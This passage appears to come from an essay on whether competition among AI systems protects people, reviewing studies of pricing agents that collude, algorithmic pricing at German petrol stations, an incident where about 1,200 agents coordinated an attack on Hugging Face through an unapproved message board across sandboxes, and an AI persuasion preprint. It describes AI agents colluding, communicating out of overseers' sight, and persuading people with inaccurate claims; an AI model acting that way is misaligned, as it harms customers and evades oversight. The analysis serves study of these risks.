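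A short-sighted seller tends to undercut its rival, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to retaliate. These results support Drexler's view that variety makes collusion harder. But a difference in size between the models did little to reduce collusion, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that a slightly weaker AI will keep a stronger one honest. Adding a third seller also raised prices, though with five sellers they were nearly competitive.

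In a further test with GPT-5-mini, the agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Regulators could require such instructions for today's models, but a misaligned AI might ignore them.

All three studies represent customers with a formula. These customers can buy less when prices rise, but they can't haggle, complain or band together. The experiments therefore don't show how agents from different AI companies would treat a human client who bargained with them. The sellers could influence each other only through prices, whereas superintelligent AIs could also talk and bargain, which should make collusion easier. On the other hand, these agents colluded in pursuit of profits they had been told to maximise, and nobody knows whether superintelligent AIs would want anything comparable from people.

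### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations with real customers in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they start using the software, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter if its behaviour changed suddenly in two ways within four weeks, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors.

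Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, report in a summary with the same title that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Only stations with local competitors gained, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not just help stations run their business better.

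In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28% for markets with two stations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with one of their own. Drivers could still choose between stations, but that choice protected them less once software set the prices at all of them.

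The study can't identify which software each station used. If two neighbouring stations bought theirs from the same supplier, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, even unintentionally. A person who switches between AI companies could have a similar problem if both companies rely on the same model.

### Agents from one developer

OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had approved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board. Each was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the other agents.

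The incident shows that agents can communicate even when their designers have tried to separate them, which makes Drexler's restrictions on messages between AIs a less reliable safeguard. It doesn't show that rival AIs would cooperate, because all the agents came from one developer and were not competing for customers.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere released it as a preprint in June 2026 and have since revised it. Its four experiments included 6,923 online participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with someone arguing for it, and then rated their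 agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
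| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment they took part in, and the other leads come from pooled results.)

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, were given paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

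In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

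These results are therefore not evidence that AI has found arguments that a good debater couldn't. A superintelligent AI might find some, or it might run into limits on how much people can read or how far they are willing to change their minds, and the experiments can't show which.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

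### Free to leave but persuaded to stay

Persuasion can weaken exit even when people keep every legal right to leave, because they decide whether to go based on what they believe about the alternatives. In the simple model of rulers and movers, an AI in the ruler's position could raise the limit on what it takes from 50 to 65 by convincing people that its rival takes 35 instead of 20.

People convinced that they had a good deal would neither leave nor complain, so persuasion would weaken both exit and voice. Outsiders might then not notice anything wrong.

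Opinions about policy are a poor guide to how easily this could happen. Most people have little at stake in a chat about a policy, but they know from experience whether a service wastes their time or money. It might be much harder for an AI to argue them out of that judgment. However, an AI that people use every day could repeat its arguments before their effect fades, which the preprint did not test. It might also need to persuade people only when they are about to leave, as companion apps try to do by making users feel guilty about saying goodbye.

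### When rivals argue back

A rival AI would have a reason to tell people when their current one is misleading them. If one AI moved a person 13 points towards staying and an equally persuasive rival moved her 13 points towards leaving, she would end up about where she started. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether opposing arguments cancel out like this, because each participant talked to only one persuader at a time.

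A rival AI first has to reach the user. Her current AI may talk to her fifty times as often as a competitor does, and if it also sorts her messages, it could block the competitor's. Even if both AIs had an equal chance to persuade her, she might end up confused, because she would hear twice as many claims and still be unable to tell which were true. Independent records of how each AI has treated other people would help her more than a third AI trying to persuade her.

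Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides in a dispute use the best available AI, the companies that supply it could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The same problem would arise if a person asked one of the competing AIs for advice on whether to leave it.

Rivals that had stopped competing for her would also have less reason to correct each other's claims. If they wanted the same thing, they might even tell her the same thing without colluding. Two AIs could argue over which of them should run a country's power grid while both assured its citizens that handing the grid to an AI was safe.
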